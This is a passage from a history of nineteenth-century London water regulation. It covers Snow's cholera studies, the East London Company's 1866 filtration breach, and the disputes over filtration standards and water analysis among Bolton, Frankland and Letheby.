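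Some people also fell ill in houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall and then died in workhouses supplied by Lambeth. Snow had traced such patients back to their homes. Fewer than 170 deaths wrongly counted against Lambeth would be enough to raise its rate from 27 to 37 per 10,000. Snow's explanation is convincing, and it means Simon's ratio is more likely to be too small than too large.

Snow's study had its own gaps. He divided the deaths with no known supplier between the companies in the same proportion as the deaths whose supplier was known, which is reasonable but cannot be checked. In 1855 he also knew only how many houses each company served in total, not in each sub-district, so his comparison that year included places where Lambeth had no customers. Coleman points out that this could bias the result if those places were unhealthier for other reasons.

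Snow's 1856 tables allow a rough check of this bias, which was small. For the first seven weeks, Southwark and Vauxhall's customers died at about eight times the rate of Lambeth's across the whole area, and at about seven times the rate in the 21 sub-districts that Lambeth's pipes reached.

Coleman also repeated the before-and-after comparison by sub-district. In the twelve that only Southwark and Vauxhall supplied, deaths rose from 135 to 147 per 10,000 between the two epidemics. In sixteen that both companies supplied, they fell from 130 to 85. The difference is large, but he found it only marginally statistically significant. The result became much stronger when he separated the four shared sub-districts where Snow knew Lambeth water was most common. Deaths there fell from 139 to 47, compared with a fall from 128 to 96 in the other twelve shared sub-districts. The more Lambeth water an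 area had, the more its death rate fell, as one would expect if the water was responsible.

In the one serious modern challenge, *Rethinking John Snow's South London study*, Koch and Denike (2006) recalculated the 1856 results and argued that Snow had made critical conceptual mistakes. Coleman (2020), in *Re-Evaluating John Snow's 1856 South London Study*, replied that they had misread the records, altered the original data and used an unsuitable statistical test. His *A Modern Statistical Re-Analysis of John Snow's 1854 South London 'Grand Experiment'* (2020) also supports water as the primary cause. The main finding does not depend on who is right about the statistics. In every district that both companies supplied, Southwark and Vauxhall's customers died at more than three times the rate of Lambeth's, and Simon found a similar difference in separate records.

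Snow overstated how far the water supply explained the deaths. He used the overall death rate among each water company's customers to predict the number of deaths in each sub-district, and thought his predictions were very close. Some were, but Borough Road had 271 deaths where he predicted 161, and one part of Lambeth had 49 where he predicted 93. Incomplete lists of houses may account for some of these differences. Crowding, poverty and spread within families probably account for some of the rest.

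### Did filtering protect anyone?

The epidemic mainly tested the source rule, since no company yet had a legal duty to filter. But Lambeth had built new works when it moved, so better treatment may have contributed to the result. Neither Snow nor Simon separated the effect of the water's source from that of its treatment.

Southwark and Vauxhall, however, seems to have already been filtering its water. An engineer quoted in an 1850 magazine article about London's waterworks said it and the Chelsea Company both filtered very efficiently. If he was right, thousands of people died after drinking well-filtered water.

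Snow's evidence suggests that the company had filters but they worked badly. In a letter of September 1854, *Communication of cholera by Thames water*, he wrote that its water went through "a coarse kind of filtration" and looked clear only to careless observers. Many customers tied a piece of linen over the tap, and Snow reported in his book that in two hours it caught about a tablespoonful of dirt, full of live water insects. The water also contained particles of excrement, visible under a microscope.

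A law that only required companies to own filters would therefore not have helped these customers, so their protection depended largely on whether anyone enforced the requirement that water be "effectually" filtered.

The Chelsea Company's supply was a partial test of better filtering. The company took water from almost the same part of the river as Southwark and Vauxhall, on the opposite bank, but filtered it more carefully and kept it in reservoirs. In 1854 the death rate in its districts was about half that in Southwark and Vauxhall's houses, though still much higher than the London average. This is weak evidence for filtration, because Chelsea also supplied some of the most fashionable parts of the city.

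Snow suspected that the reservoirs had done more good than the filters, by giving the agent of cholera time to decompose. He based this on Millbank Prison, which filtered its own Thames water through sand and charcoal until it looked as clear as Chelsea's. In 1849, 4.3 per cent of its prisoners died of cholera, compared with 1.6 per cent at Tothill Fields, a nearby prison with Chelsea water. Millbank changed to well water in August 1854, and the disease stopped within three or four days, although an outbreak in a closed institution might have been ending by then anyway.

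The Grand Junction Company's case makes it harder still to separate the causes. Its intake at Brentford was within reach of the tide, but it had large reservoirs and its officers said it filtered its water. Its customers suffered very little cholera, apart from those near one contaminated well. The distance from central London, the storage, the filters or all three may have protected them. The evidence from 1854 strongly supports moving the intakes but is little help in judging how well a good filter would work on its own.

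### An accepted effect and a disputed cause

Simon expected his report to end any doubt that foul water was dangerous during a cholera epidemic, but he did not accept Snow's explanation. He thought some unknown influence travelled the world and acted like a ferment, turning organic filth into poison wherever there was enough of it. On this view, "fecalised drinking-water and fecalised air equally may breed and convey the poison".

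His figures could not rule out that bad air also did harm, because both groups of customers breathed the same air. Comparing them could measure only the effect of the water. Simon said plainly that he was describing one cause and not denying others. Supporters of miasma theory could accept the result by adding water to their list of causes. Coleman considers this response unfortunate but not irrational.

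Simon had also sat on the Board of Health's scientific committee, which concluded in 1855 that the distribution of cholera in London depended less on water than on air. *A Rivalry of Foulness* (Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues, 1998) describes how the committee investigated the outbreak around Broad Street in Soho and rejected Snow's view that the street's pump had caused it. Its microscopist, Arthur Hill Hassall, saw huge numbers of tiny moving organisms in patients' stools but decided that they flourished there because of the disease and did not cause it.

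By 1856 a parish inquiry had found strong evidence against the Broad Street pump, but Simon still had doubts. The well was foul, he wrote, but so were shallow wells all over London, and most had caused no such disaster. Snow, however, took much the same fact as evidence that ordinary filth did not cause cholera, and that water became dangerous only when the specific agent of the disease got into it. Sewage had leaked into the Broad Street well for months while hundreds of people drank from it, and few fell ill. Then someone who used the leaking privy caught cholera, and more than five hundred people fell ill within two or three days.

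John Sutherland, the board's chief inspector, thought the disagreement had little practical importance because both sides wanted cleaner water. He was right as far as the choice of a river intake went, but Paneth and colleagues argue that the disagreement mattered a great deal for other measures. Officials spent heavily on spreading lime in the streets around Broad Street to counter the vapours, and those who denied that cholera was contagious did not provide for isolating patients or for safer nursing.

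Southwark and Vauxhall had moved its intake by the time Simon reported, and he judged its new water as good as Lambeth's, or nearly. He was less satisfied with the Act, and called the reform "imperfect and precarious" as long as towns above Teddington had the right to drain into the river.

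## The 1866 epidemic and the East London Company's breach

The filtration duty had been in force for ten years when cholera next became epidemic in London, in the summer of 1866. The East London Company seemed to be complying. It took water from the Lea at Lea Bridge, above the reach of the tide, and filtered it there. The filtered water then flowed down a covered aqueduct to the company's older works at Old Ford, where engines pumped it into the mains (Higham, 2022, *The East London Waterworks Scandal*). Old Ford stood beside the tidal part of the river, in the last part of London where Bazalgette had yet to finish his new sewers, so raw sewage still ran into the Lea.

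### The outbreak and the company's denial

On 27 June a labourer named Hedges and his wife died of cholera at Bromley, a district on the Lea. According to Halliday's *William Farr* (2000), their water-closet emptied into the river at Bow Bridge, near the Old Ford reservoirs. In mid-July cholera was still killing only 20 people a week in the East End. A week later the weekly toll was fifteen times higher, according to figures given by Luckin.

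| Week ending | Cholera deaths in the East End |
|---|---|
| 14 July | 20 |
| 21 July | 308 |
| 28 July | 818 |
| 4 August | 916 |
| 11 August | 673 |
| 18 August | 369 |
| 25 August | 198 |
| 1 September | 122 |
| 8 September | 74 |

According to the Geological Society's *The Blue Plague*, cholera killed 5,548 people in London over 23 weeks, 3,909 of them in the East End. Other counts for the East End range from nearly 3,800 to nearly 4,000. On the Geological Society's figures, the East End had about a fifth of London's population but 70 per cent of its cholera deaths. In the worst week, its share was about 87 per cent.

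By the end of July Farr suspected the water. In 1855 he had sat with Simon on the committee that blamed the air more than the water, and Halliday thinks the East London epidemic finally convinced him. On 31 July Farr wrote to Edward Frankland, the chemist who advised him on London's water, that the deaths reminded him of "the Southwark slaughter" of 1854.

Farr had said the company was still using an open canal that linked one of its works to the river. On 2 August the company's chief engineer, Charles Greaves, replied in The Times that Farr's office had consulted out-of-date maps and that the company had supplied "not a drop of unfiltered water" for several years.

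Farr had also seen from his maps that Old Ford had two uncovered reservoirs besides its covered one. Luckin treats these as a clear breach of the Act. The Act exempted water that was filtered afterwards, but the company's filter beds were upstream at Lea Bridge, so its water was filtered before it reached Old Ford. The company's best defence was therefore Greaves's claim that it never drew on the open reservoirs, though he conceded that they were still connected to the wells from which the engines pumped.

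On 3 August Farr visited Old Ford. He asked Frankland's assistant to analyse water from the covered and uncovered reservoirs, and from Lea Bridge before and after filtration. The analyses revealed nothing. But two customers said they had found eels in their pipes, which is hard to explain if all the water had passed through sand.

On 7 August Corry, the minister who answered for the Privy Council's health work, reassured the Commons that the company's water was as free from organic matter as that of other companies. According to Hansard, he also cited an engineer's report that nothing harmful could reach the water between the filter beds and the customers' cisterns. But he said the engineer had inspected works at Enfield, well upstream of Old Ford.

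According to Orton's *Special Report upon the Cholera Epidemic of 1866*, the company's workmen were ready to swear that nobody had opened the sluice from the open reservoirs for two years. By Christmas Greaves had admitted that there was an "implied sanction" to draw on unfiltered water when demand was exceptionally high. Higham describes this as a nod and a wink to the foreman at Old Ford. Greaves's only justification was that the chemist Henry Letheby had assured him the emergency supply was of the highest standard. Luckin writes that the British Medical Journal later published evidence that the company had delivered unfiltered water several times in 1864, 1865 and 1866.

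### What the district death rates show

Cholera killed 116 people per 10,000 in Stepney, 97 in St George-in-the-East, 89 in Poplar, 76 in Whitechapel, 64 in Mile End Old Town and 63 in Bethnal Green. South of the Thames, the rates ranged from 1 in St George, Southwark, to 9 in Rotherhithe, except in Greenwich, where the rate was 20. Luckin reproduces these official figures.

Twelve years earlier, Southwark and Vauxhall's customers had died at a rate of 130 per 10,000. Their districts were still low-lying, and many residents were still poor. If low ground and poverty were enough to cause an epidemic, Bermondsey and Rotherhithe should have had one in 1866. But the water had changed. Southwark and Vauxhall now took it from above Teddington Lock and had a legal duty to filter it effectually.

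The Act should not get all the credit for the difference between east and south, though. Cholera had already been getting less deadly in London, killing 62, 43 and then 18 people per 10,000 in three successive epidemics, according to the Vestry of St. George the Martyr, Southwark's *Annual Report of the Medical Officer of Health*. Most of the city also had Bazalgette's sewers by 1866. And nobody knows whether the agent of cholera got into the Thames above the lock that summer. If it did not, the move upriver would have protected south London even without filters, and the epidemic did not test the filters there.

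Comparisons within east London are more informative about the cause. Shoreditch bordered Bethnal Green but got most of its water from the New River Company, and its death rate was 11 per 10,000, compared with 63 in Bethnal Green. The Medical Officer of Health for Bethnal Green also reported that districts supplied from Old Ford suffered, while those supplied from the same company's reservoirs at Lea Bridge were nearly free of cholera. This was his observation, and he gave no death rates for the Lea Bridge districts. If he was right, the water left the filter beds in reasonable condition and became dangerous between there and the pumps.

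Netten Radcliffe, who investigated the outbreak for the government medical department under Simon, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. With help from the geologist William Whitaker, he plotted the deaths up to 21 July on a geological map. The Geological Society explains that places with the same ground and elevation as the worst-hit streets had hardly any deaths. The worst-hit places shared a water supply from Old Ford.

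### Why chemistry found nothing

Chemists still could not detect whatever carried cholera, and they did not even agree on how much organic matter the water contained. Orton, the medical officer for Limehouse, compared two chemists' results for the company's water. On 1 July, just before the outbreak, Frankland had found 1.40 grains of organic matter per gallon and considered the water unusually bad. Letheby had found 0.40 grains that month, the same as in April, May and June.

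Letheby and Frankland may have tested different water. Letheby took his sample from the main that served the London Hospital and part of Whitechapel, and Orton could not find out where Frankland's came from. Timing could also have mattered, because the company added unfiltered water only when its supply ran short, and a sample from an ordinary day would not have contained any. By the time Farr asked for his analyses, the epidemic was at its height and the water that started it had long since gone through the pipes.

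Even perfect sampling might have found nothing, because a small quantity of infected sewage can make water deadly without noticeably raising its total organic matter. Supporters of the water theory warned the public that water could be extremely poisonous and still pass the most delicate chemical test. They were right, but a sceptic had reason to doubt them. They were blaming an invisible poison in water that tested clean, and it was not obvious what evidence could prove them wrong.

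Clean test results continued to count in the company's favour after Greaves's admission. In 1867, *The eleventh annual report* of the Vestry of Mile End Old Town described the local water as equal to, and often better than, that of other London companies, and cited frequent chemical analyses as proof.

### Doubt about the cause as a defence

Letheby did more than anyone to use this uncertainty in the company's defence. He had succeeded Simon as medical officer to the City of London and regularly tested the company's water for the city's medical officers. Higham writes that he was also on the company's payroll. That is a good reason to distrust his reassurances, but his arguments still need an answer because most of London's medical officers openly or tacitly agreed with him.

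The Medical Officer of Health for the City of London set out in his official report what it would take to accept the "water hypothesis". Its supporters had to prove clearly that choleraic matter had polluted the water. They had to show that the outbreak across the district coincided with the distribution of that water, with no notable cases where people received the water but disease did not follow. They also had to show that the disease was strictly confined to the area of supply and that people who used other water had escaped similar losses.

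Hardly any epidemic could meet all these conditions. Cholera also spreads from person to person, which carries it beyond the area of supply, and many people who swallow the agent do not fall seriously ill. Proof of pollution was the hardest condition to meet, since Letheby himself stressed that chemists had no way to find the supposed poison.

Letheby's objections to the details were stronger. Some people had traced the outbreak to the Hedges' privy, and he listed the steps this required. The discharges had to pass through the sewers into the Lea, travel upstream and soak through into the company's works, all while a large river diluted them. He thought much of this highly improbable, but the river was tidal at Old Ford, so water regularly flowed upstream. He also described the open reservoir as "rarely used", which does not match Greaves's assurance that the company had not supplied a drop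 of unfiltered water in years.

Both Letheby and Orton stressed the claim that teetotallers, who drank the company's water unboiled, had escaped cholera. Orton's figures are less favourable to the company than he believed. Two temperance societies with a total of 2,650 members had lost seven to cholera, or about 26 per 10,000, which is well below the rates in the surrounding districts but above the London average of 18. Members of such societies may also have been better fed and housed than their neighbours. Orton added that nineteen out of twenty of the adults who died had consumed water only in cooked food, but they could still have swallowed unboiled water from washed dishes or raw vegetables.

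Some of Orton's other cases are harder to dismiss. An institution for pauper children in Limehouse stood within a hundred yards of streets where many people died. Its 400 children drank the water all day, and Orton reported not one case of common diarrhoea among them. In Ratcliff, eight people died in the thirty houses of Bower Street, but nobody died in Havering Street, which had the same number of similar houses on the same level. Radcliffe replied to such objections that a few local exceptions should not outweigh a pattern that held across the whole district. He was right to give the pattern more weight, though he could not explain every exception.

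The company could also choose among rival theories. On 6 August the engineer to the River Lea Trust, Nathaniel Beardmore, wrote to Farr's office that crowding, poor drainage and bad food were more likely causes than water. He noted that the East End was full of dock labourers, sailors and laundresses, and people of his class thought the habits of such workers made them prone to cholera. The medical officer for Greenwich blamed closeness to the Thames. His Kensington counterpart blamed drainage, crowding and clay soil, reflecting the German scientist Max von Pettenkofer's view that cholera needed the right ground conditions to become epidemic. Orton counted about a dozen schools of thought, and found that Snow and Budd's theory was among the most criticised.

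These explanations contradicted one another. Orton calculated that Poplar, with only 34 people to the acre, had lost 93 in every 10,000 to cholera and diarrhoea by the start of September. Bethnal Green had 145 people to the acre and was notoriously poor, but had lost 62. He concluded that something other than water must be at work, and blamed fumes from the canals and Bow Creek that an east wind had carried over the district. Yet his figures are at least as strong evidence against Beardmore's explanation. The company did not have to reconcile these theories, since any of them was enough to cast doubt on water as the cause.

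Letheby, the Medical Officer of Health for the City of London, obscured the pattern further by averaging death rates from 1849, 1854 and 1866 in his table of rich and poor districts. The average was 21.1 per 10,000 in wealthy St George, Hanover Square, and 57.3 in Bethnal Green, a moderate gap that poverty might explain. In 1866 alone, the rates were 2 and 63.

### Captain Tyler's finding

Residents of the East End had formed a water association under the rector of Bethnal Green, and its petition led the Board of Trade to appoint Captain Tyler as inspector. In February 1867 he had the Old Ford reservoir nearly emptied. The Medical Officer of Health for Bethnal Green waded in with about thirty scientific men, and they found foul water oozing in at several places. They also learned that the company had not cleaned the reservoir since building it in 1855. Tyler advised the company to close it.

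Contaminated water could therefore have entered the supply either through the foreman, who could have let it in from the open reservoirs, or by leaking in from the polluted ground and river. Higham reports that the official inquiry thought the foreman's topping-up was the most likely cause. But if the leak was to blame, the breach that Greaves admitted did not cause the deaths.

Tyler reported "a distinct infringement of the provisions of the 1852 Act". He declined to find, as the petitioners had also asked, that the water was "the principal if not the sole cause of the fearful mortality". One of his reasons was that any soluble poison in the water would have been considerably diluted. That argument is sensible for arsenic but fails for a living organism, which can multiply inside the person who swallows it. His other reason was the condition of the district. The Medical Officer of Health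 for Wandsworth quoted Tyler's description of a house in Hare Street where 34 people shared one water butt.

Other official bodies also treated the company's breach as a separate question from what caused the deaths. The Rivers Pollution Commissioners deplored the company's laxness in letting filtered water mix with untreated water, but also pointed to insanitary "local conditions". A parliamentary select committee on the company's bills originally planned to express "entire concurrence" with the Board of Trade's criticism. According to Luckin, it then revised its conclusions to say that defective sanitation and other causes might equally explain the spread of cholera.

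Even Simon was cautious about blaming the water. He wanted closer public supervision of the companies, and said that commerce had never before held such a "power of life and death". But in a note to Radcliffe's report he asked whether it was necessary to assume that people had drunk the water, and offered an explanation like Pettenkofer's. Of the leading figures, Luckin counts only Farr, Frankland and Radcliffe as fully supporting the view that water had spread the epidemic.

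### A proven breach without a penalty

The East London Company seems not to have been penalised for its breach. In March 1875 Sir Charles Dilke asked whether companies that failed to supply pure water were liable to a £100 fine under the earlier Act, and whether anyone had ever enforced it. According to Hansard, the responsible minister, Sclater-Booth, knew of no penalty under that Act. He would probably have known if the company had been fined for the worst failure of London's water since 1854.

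The enforcement procedure helps to explain this. In July 1872 another minister told the Commons that the Board of Trade could not itself fine a company. According to Hansard, the Board first had to serve a notice requiring the company to remove the cause of complaint, and it could go to court only if the company then failed to take reasonable steps. A company could therefore supply unfiltered water for years and avoid a fine by stopping when somebody found out.

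The finding itself was secure, however, because Tyler only had to establish that the company had put unfiltered water into its mains, and Greaves had already admitted it. Tyler did not need to know what cholera was, how it had reached Old Ford or which customers it had killed. In July 1867 the directors wrote to the Board of Trade to dispute what the public had concluded from his report. They quoted his more tentative phrases out of context and presented their recent improvements as more than the law required, but the Board refused to reconsider.

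A case based on the quality of the water would have been much weaker. The Act set no test for "pure and wholesome" water, and even Frankland's assistant had found nothing wrong with the company's water. Holding the company responsible for the deaths would have been harder still, because all of Letheby's objections would have mattered. Section 4 made them irrelevant because it required the company to filter its water whether or not anyone could prove that unfiltered water was harmful.

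The drawback of defining the offence without reference to harm was that the penalty was the same whether the unfiltered water made nobody ill or killed thousands. The breach was also hard to discover, because chemical tests could not establish it and the company had denied it in a national newspaper. An official who could visit Old Ford unannounced might have caught the foreman in 1864 or 1865, but London did not yet have a Water Examiner.

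Parliament acted on the river before there was agreement about the cause. The Lea Conservancy Act 1868 prohibited most towns above the companies' intakes from draining into the Lea, and Stephen Cave, who had introduced the bill, said the cholera outbreak was the reason for it. The towns complained bitterly that they were paying to protect London. Acton Ayrton, who had chaired the committee that examined the bill, told the Commons in February 1872 that cholera had come to the port of London from Amsterdam and was "in no way to be attributed to the water supply", according to Hansard.

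## Inspectors and chemists without a reliable test, 1867 to 1883

The East London Company's breach had gone unnoticed because nobody regularly inspected its works. In 1871 the Home Secretary, Bruce, introduced a bill that would have changed this. It was mainly meant to give London the constant supply that the 1852 Act had failed to deliver, but it also provided for a government analyst to test the water continually. The Metropolitan Board of Works, which built London's main sewers and embankments, would write rules for household plumbing and have the power to buy out the companies.

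The companies objected, and ministers gave way on several points. Bruce told the Commons in May 1871 that the companies would now draft the plumbing rules themselves, and that compulsory purchase would wait unless both sides agreed on terms. According to Hansard, the MP Craufurd complained that the government had settled with the companies and left consumers "out in the cold". Another member pointed out that Craufurd was a director of the Kent Company. The bill that passed as the Metropolis Water Act 1871 also dropped the analyst. The Spectator's *London Water* (July 1872) called the Act "far feebler" than the government's first version.

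The new rules on fittings dealt with a real problem. Companies feared that a constant supply would drain away through bad plumbing, and Hardy describes leaking joints and dripping taps as commonplace. Where several houses shared a pipe, the occupant of the main house often took the neighbours' water by tying down the ballcock, the float valve that shuts off a full cistern. According to The London Gazette's *Metropolis Water*, the Act gave the companies six months to draft regulations against waste and contamination, but the regulations had no force until the Board of Trade confirmed them. The Board confirmed an amended set in August 1872.

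The same rules also gave the companies a reason to refuse a constant supply. A public authority could now request it on behalf of a district, without the signatures from four-fifths of the customers that the 1852 law had required. But the company could refuse if more than a fifth of the premises still lacked the regulation fittings two months later, which Hardy says cost about £5. In June 1873 an MP called the clause "altogether inoperative" for providing high-pressure water against fires, and according to Hansard, the minister replied that he had taken no steps.

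### An examiner who could only report

The Board of Trade appointed a Water Examiner for London instead of an analyst. It chose Major Francis Bolton, a military engineer who had worked on signalling apparatus and lighthouses. The Board's president, Chichester Fortescue, told the Commons in February 1872 that Bolton was to examine the companies' reservoirs and filter beds at least once a month and to report on the state of filtration, with special reports when needed (Hansard). By 1887 the Examiner was also checking the water at the intakes and after filtration. His monthly reports by then went to the Local Government Board, which had become the main department for public health.

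Bolton could inspect and publish, but only the Board of Trade could take legal action, and the Board could not order a company to abandon a poor source. Fortescue said in April 1872 that the Board had "no power whatever" to regulate sources, apart from the ban on taking water below Teddington Lock (Hansard). He overstated this, since the 1852 Act required the Board's approval for new sources, but he was right about existing intakes above the lock.

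In his report for 1871, the Medical Officer of Health for Kensington summarised the chemists' dispute over London's water but declined to judge between such eminent men. He did not think he needed to, because people "might, at least, have clean water" if the Board of Trade enforced the filtration clause. He blamed the dirt mainly on how the Board was using its existing powers. He also wanted the law to make companies store enough water to avoid pumping from the river during floods, when mud overwhelmed their filters.

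The Board had some excuse, because before Bolton's appointment it had no official whose job was to look for breaches. But it could hardly have been unaware of the problem. Frankland, who analysed London's water for the Registrar General, reported that only two of the seven companies using river water had filtered it efficiently from 1869 to 1871. Two others, the Chelsea and the Lambeth, periodically delivered water too muddy for household use.

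Bolton's first special report largely confirmed the Kensington complaint. He found that the Lambeth and the Southwark and Vauxhall companies had at times supplied badly filtered water the previous winter. Floods had fouled the river while both companies were rebuilding their works, and they had too little storage to wait for it to clear, so they hurried the water through. According to Hansard, Fortescue decided against legal proceedings for the time being because the companies were already adding reservoirs and filters. Like earlier breaches, this one went unpunished, but an official had discovered it within months and without an epidemic to prompt him.

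Publicity partly made up for the lack of penalties. George Graham, the Registrar General, wrote in May 1872 that nothing had had "so great an effect" on the companies as Frankland's published descriptions of their water. Graham was not a neutral witness, because he was defending his own analyst. But the Southwark and Vauxhall Company did seem to respond to public pressure. After water ran short in Bermondsey and Rotherhithe that summer, the company decided to build two large reservoirs at Nunhead, which The Spectator attributed to alarm at the outcry.

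### Bolton's filtration rate

To report on whether a company was filtering "effectually", Bolton had to decide what the word meant. He tried chemistry first. In December 1871 the vestry, or parish council, of St Mary, Newington, petitioned him about its bad water. Bolton found microscopic animals, fungi and debris in it, and a brownish sediment settled when it stood. He nevertheless approved the water because it met a performance standard he had taken from a manual of hygiene, which allowed three grains of organic or volatile matter per gallon. The sample had only 1.9. According to Hamlin, the secretary of the Rivers Pollution Commission, of which Frankland was a member, then sent Bolton a chilling letter for misunderstanding the chemistry.

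The working rule he later adopted concerned the waterworks instead. The Medical Officer of Health for Kensington quoted it in the 1880s. Effectual filtration, according to Bolton, depended on three conditions:

- a large enough area of properly built filter beds, which the company kept clean and topped up with fresh sand
- a controlled and limited speed of filtration
- settling reservoirs large enough for the company to avoid taking in muddy water during long floods

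For the second condition, he specified that water should pass through the bed at no more than 540 gallons per square yard in 24 hours, or 2.5 gallons per square foot per hour. At that speed, the water standing on the sand would sink by slightly less than five inches an hour. An acre of filter bed could therefore treat at most about 2.6 million gallons a day.

An inspector could check the filtration rate without a laboratory, from the area of the beds in use and the volume of water that had passed through them. In 1886 the West Middlesex Company averaged 1.5 gallons per square foot per hour, the Chelsea 1.75 and the Grand Junction slightly over 1.8. The Kensington officer, who had blamed the Board in his report for 1871 for not enforcing the clause, could now compare these figures with the limit and conclude that the companies were fully meeting this requirement of the Act.

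Parliament had not voted for any of these numbers. Bolton proposed that his rate should serve "for all practical purposes" as a standard, and medical officers repeated it in their reports. After Bolton's death, the Medical Officer of Health for Kensington described it as generally agreed. A vague duty had become a process rule that officials could check, but only by custom, so a company that exceeded the rate could still have argued in court that its water was effectually filtered.

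The rule also had technical gaps. A yearly average could hide a few days of hurried filtering during a flood, which was what had gone wrong in the winter of 1871–72. The rule did not cover the depth or condition of the sand, and the beds varied widely. One of Chelsea's was eight feet thick, including four and a half feet of sand, while a newer design at the Grand Junction works was three feet thick, including two feet of sand. Nor had anyone shown that water filtered at 2.5 gallons an hour was safe to drink, and people still usually judged filtered water by whether it looked clear.

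### Frankland's measure of past sewage

Frankland, meanwhile, was telling Londoners that filtering could not make their river water safe. His post had no statutory basis, and Rylands Blog's *Sir Edward Frankland* (2025) calls it semi-official. In his first year he had found the water generally satisfactory. Then, during the 1866 epidemic, chemists found nothing unusual in the East London Company's water while its customers were dying.

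That November, in an experiment Hamlin describes, Frankland mixed the watery stools of a cholera patient with 500 times as much distilled water. He filtered the mixture and measured how much oxygen it took from potassium permanganate, a common test for organic matter. It took 0.04 parts per 100,000, compared with 0.07 for ordinary Thames water, so by this test the diluted stools were purer than the river. He concluded that chemists would probably never be able to detect the poison.

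He therefore began to measure where the water had been. When sewage decays in a river or in soil, much of its nitrogen ends up as ammonia, nitrites and nitrates, which stay dissolved and which a chemist can measure. Frankland converted this "inorganic nitrogen" into an amount of sewage and called the result "previous sewage contamination". His textbook, *Water Analysis*, gives the formula:

P = 10,000 × (N − 0.032)

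N is the inorganic nitrogen in 100,000 parts of water, and 0.032 is an allowance for the nitrogen that rain already contains. Frankland assumed that 100,000 parts of London sewage held 10 parts of nitrogen, so each part of nitrogen represented 10,000 parts of sewage. In his example, a sample has 0.326 parts of inorganic nitrogen, which leaves 0.294 after subtracting 0.032. Multiplying by 10,000 gives 2,940. He would report that 100,000 pounds of this water contained the mineral remains of as much animal matter as is found in 2,940 pounds of sewage.

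Frankland agreed that the nitrates were harmless. In 1868 the Duke of Richmond, who chaired a royal commission on water supply, asked him whether the water was therefore wholesome, and he replied that he had not meant to go so far. He treated the nitrates as evidence that sewage had been in the water, and was concerned that something more durable might have come with it. He asked the commissioners to imagine an egg dropped into the Thames at Oxford. The river would probably destroy a beaten egg before it reached Teddington, but an unbroken one would arrive intact. He thought living germs might survive in the same way after the rest of the sewage had decayed.

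His second reason, which did not depend on germs, was that whatever had purified the water might stop working. For example, heavy rain could overwhelm the soil around a shallow well, and sewage that the soil had been converting to harmless nitrates would then reach the well untreated.

### Letheby's objection

Letheby, the companies' analyst, attacked the "previous sewage contamination" measure in April 1869 before London's medical officers of health. He said that organic matter in Thames water had fallen over two decades from between four and six grains per gallon to about half a grain, yet official reports kept alarming the public with this improper expression. He argued that it suggested the water contained sewage, when the water contained only what was left after the sewage had broken down. The same substances, he said, were present "in all the food we eat".

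Letheby was right about the chemistry and about the name. A high figure could mean that a great deal of sewage had been thoroughly purified, but a newspaper reader who saw thousands of pounds of contamination could not have guessed that. Frankland also conceded at first that some inorganic nitrogen did not come from sewage or animal waste, although by 1869 he maintained that only water contaminated by sewage or manure had higher levels than rain.

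Frankland was right on the question that mattered more for health. An organism could survive a journey that destroyed the matter around it, so harmless remains did not prove that the water was safe. Letheby had said much the same in 1866, when he warned that living germs might resist oxidation and that chemists should not be dogmatic. Yet by February 1867, with no new test to justify the change, he was affirming in evidence for the East London Company that analysis accurately reflected whether water was healthy.

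Frankland's number did not measure danger either, as the averages in his own textbook make clear. The last column applies his formula to them.

| Source of water | Inorganic nitrogen, parts per 100,000 | Previous sewage contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Upland streams and lakes | Rarely above 0.03 | 0 |
| Surface water from farmland | 0.22 | 1,880 |
| Springs | 0.4 | 3,680 |
| Deep wells | 0.5 | 4,680 |

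Deep wells have the highest figure, yet Frankland considered their water among the safest and later urged London to use it. He explained that their contamination was generally so remote, and the water had passed through so much rock, that germs were very unlikely to have survived. This was sensible, but he was judging the water by its source and using the figure mainly to draw attention to sources he already distrusted. In terms of the 1852 Act, he wanted a stricter source rule, under which London would give up any river that took in sewage. Slower filtering by a company would not have satisfied him, though he agreed that better filters would reduce the risk.

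### Science as an instrument of policy

Hamlin uses disputes like this one to argue that people on every side used scientific arguments to obtain the water standards they already wanted, and that the standards did not follow from scientific discovery. London was then considering whether to pipe its water from Wales or the Lake District, and whether to buy out the companies. The case for both changes was stronger if the Thames was found unsafe, so a finding that it was safe protected the companies' property.

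The strongest support for this view is that the rivals largely agreed on their measurements. After Letheby died in 1876, Charles Meymott Tidy succeeded him as the companies' analyst and became Frankland's chief opponent. Frankland wrote that his figures for organic carbon and Tidy's for oxygen consumed ran parallel in 1,418 of 1,686 samples of London's river water. The two men also proposed a joint scale for classifying water by its organic purity. Hamlin adds that the companies' chemists praised the water although they generally found more impurity in it than Frankland, who condemned it.

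Both sides also competed to look official. Bolton printed the companies' analyses in his monthly reports alongside Frankland's. In 1883 Tidy and two eminent colleagues, William Crookes and William Odling, were issuing reports in type that resembled that of a government paper. They addressed these in large capitals to the president of the Local Government Board. When officials complained, the chemists changed the wording but kept the official look.

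Hamlin's thesis explains less well why Frankland changed his mind. Frankland had been content with the Thames, and he took up the campaign only after an epidemic and an experiment gave him good reason to distrust his tests. Politics may explain how he presented his results, but the tests did fail. Hamlin allows for this, since he does not regard the scientific arguments as arbitrary.

Bolton's filtration rate is also an awkward case for the thesis. The chemists had little reason to fight over it, because it was not a measure of what was in the water. Politics may still have helped it gain acceptance, since the three companies serving Kensington were already well within the limit and could agree to it at no cost.

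Frankland's proposed limits on what towns and factories could discharge into rivers faced much more resistance. Manufacturers called them impossible to meet. Crookes objected that they relied on measurements of organic carbon and nitrogen that only Frankland's method could provide. One medical officer estimated that the apparatus cost at least 13 guineas and that an ordinary doctor would need six months to learn to use it. Parliament passed the Rivers Pollution Prevention Act in 1876 without numerical limits, but courts used Frankland's limits to decide what counted as pollution.

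## Bacteriology gives "effectually filtered" a meaning, 1884 to 1916

Early in 1884 the German physician Robert Koch reported from Calcutta that he had found a comma-shaped bacterium in the intestines of people with cholera and had grown it outside the body. Sceptics soon claimed to have seen the same organism in the mouths of healthy people and in the water of places without cholera. In 1893 Koch wrote in *Professor Koch on the Bacteriological Diagnosis of Cholera, Water-Filtration and Cholera* that other researchers had quickly refuted these claims. Doctors had since found the bacterium regularly in epidemics in France, Italy, Spain and South America.

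For London's waterworks, Koch's method of growing bacteria mattered more than the cholera organism. An analyst mixed a cubic centimetre of water with warm liquid gelatine and poured the mixture onto a plate to set. Each living bacterium stayed in one place and multiplied into a colony large enough to see, and after a few days the analyst counted the colonies. Nearly all of them came from harmless species, so the count could not show whether the water contained cholera. But unlike the chemists' measurements, the count rose and fell with the condition of the filter.

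### How a filter bed works and fails

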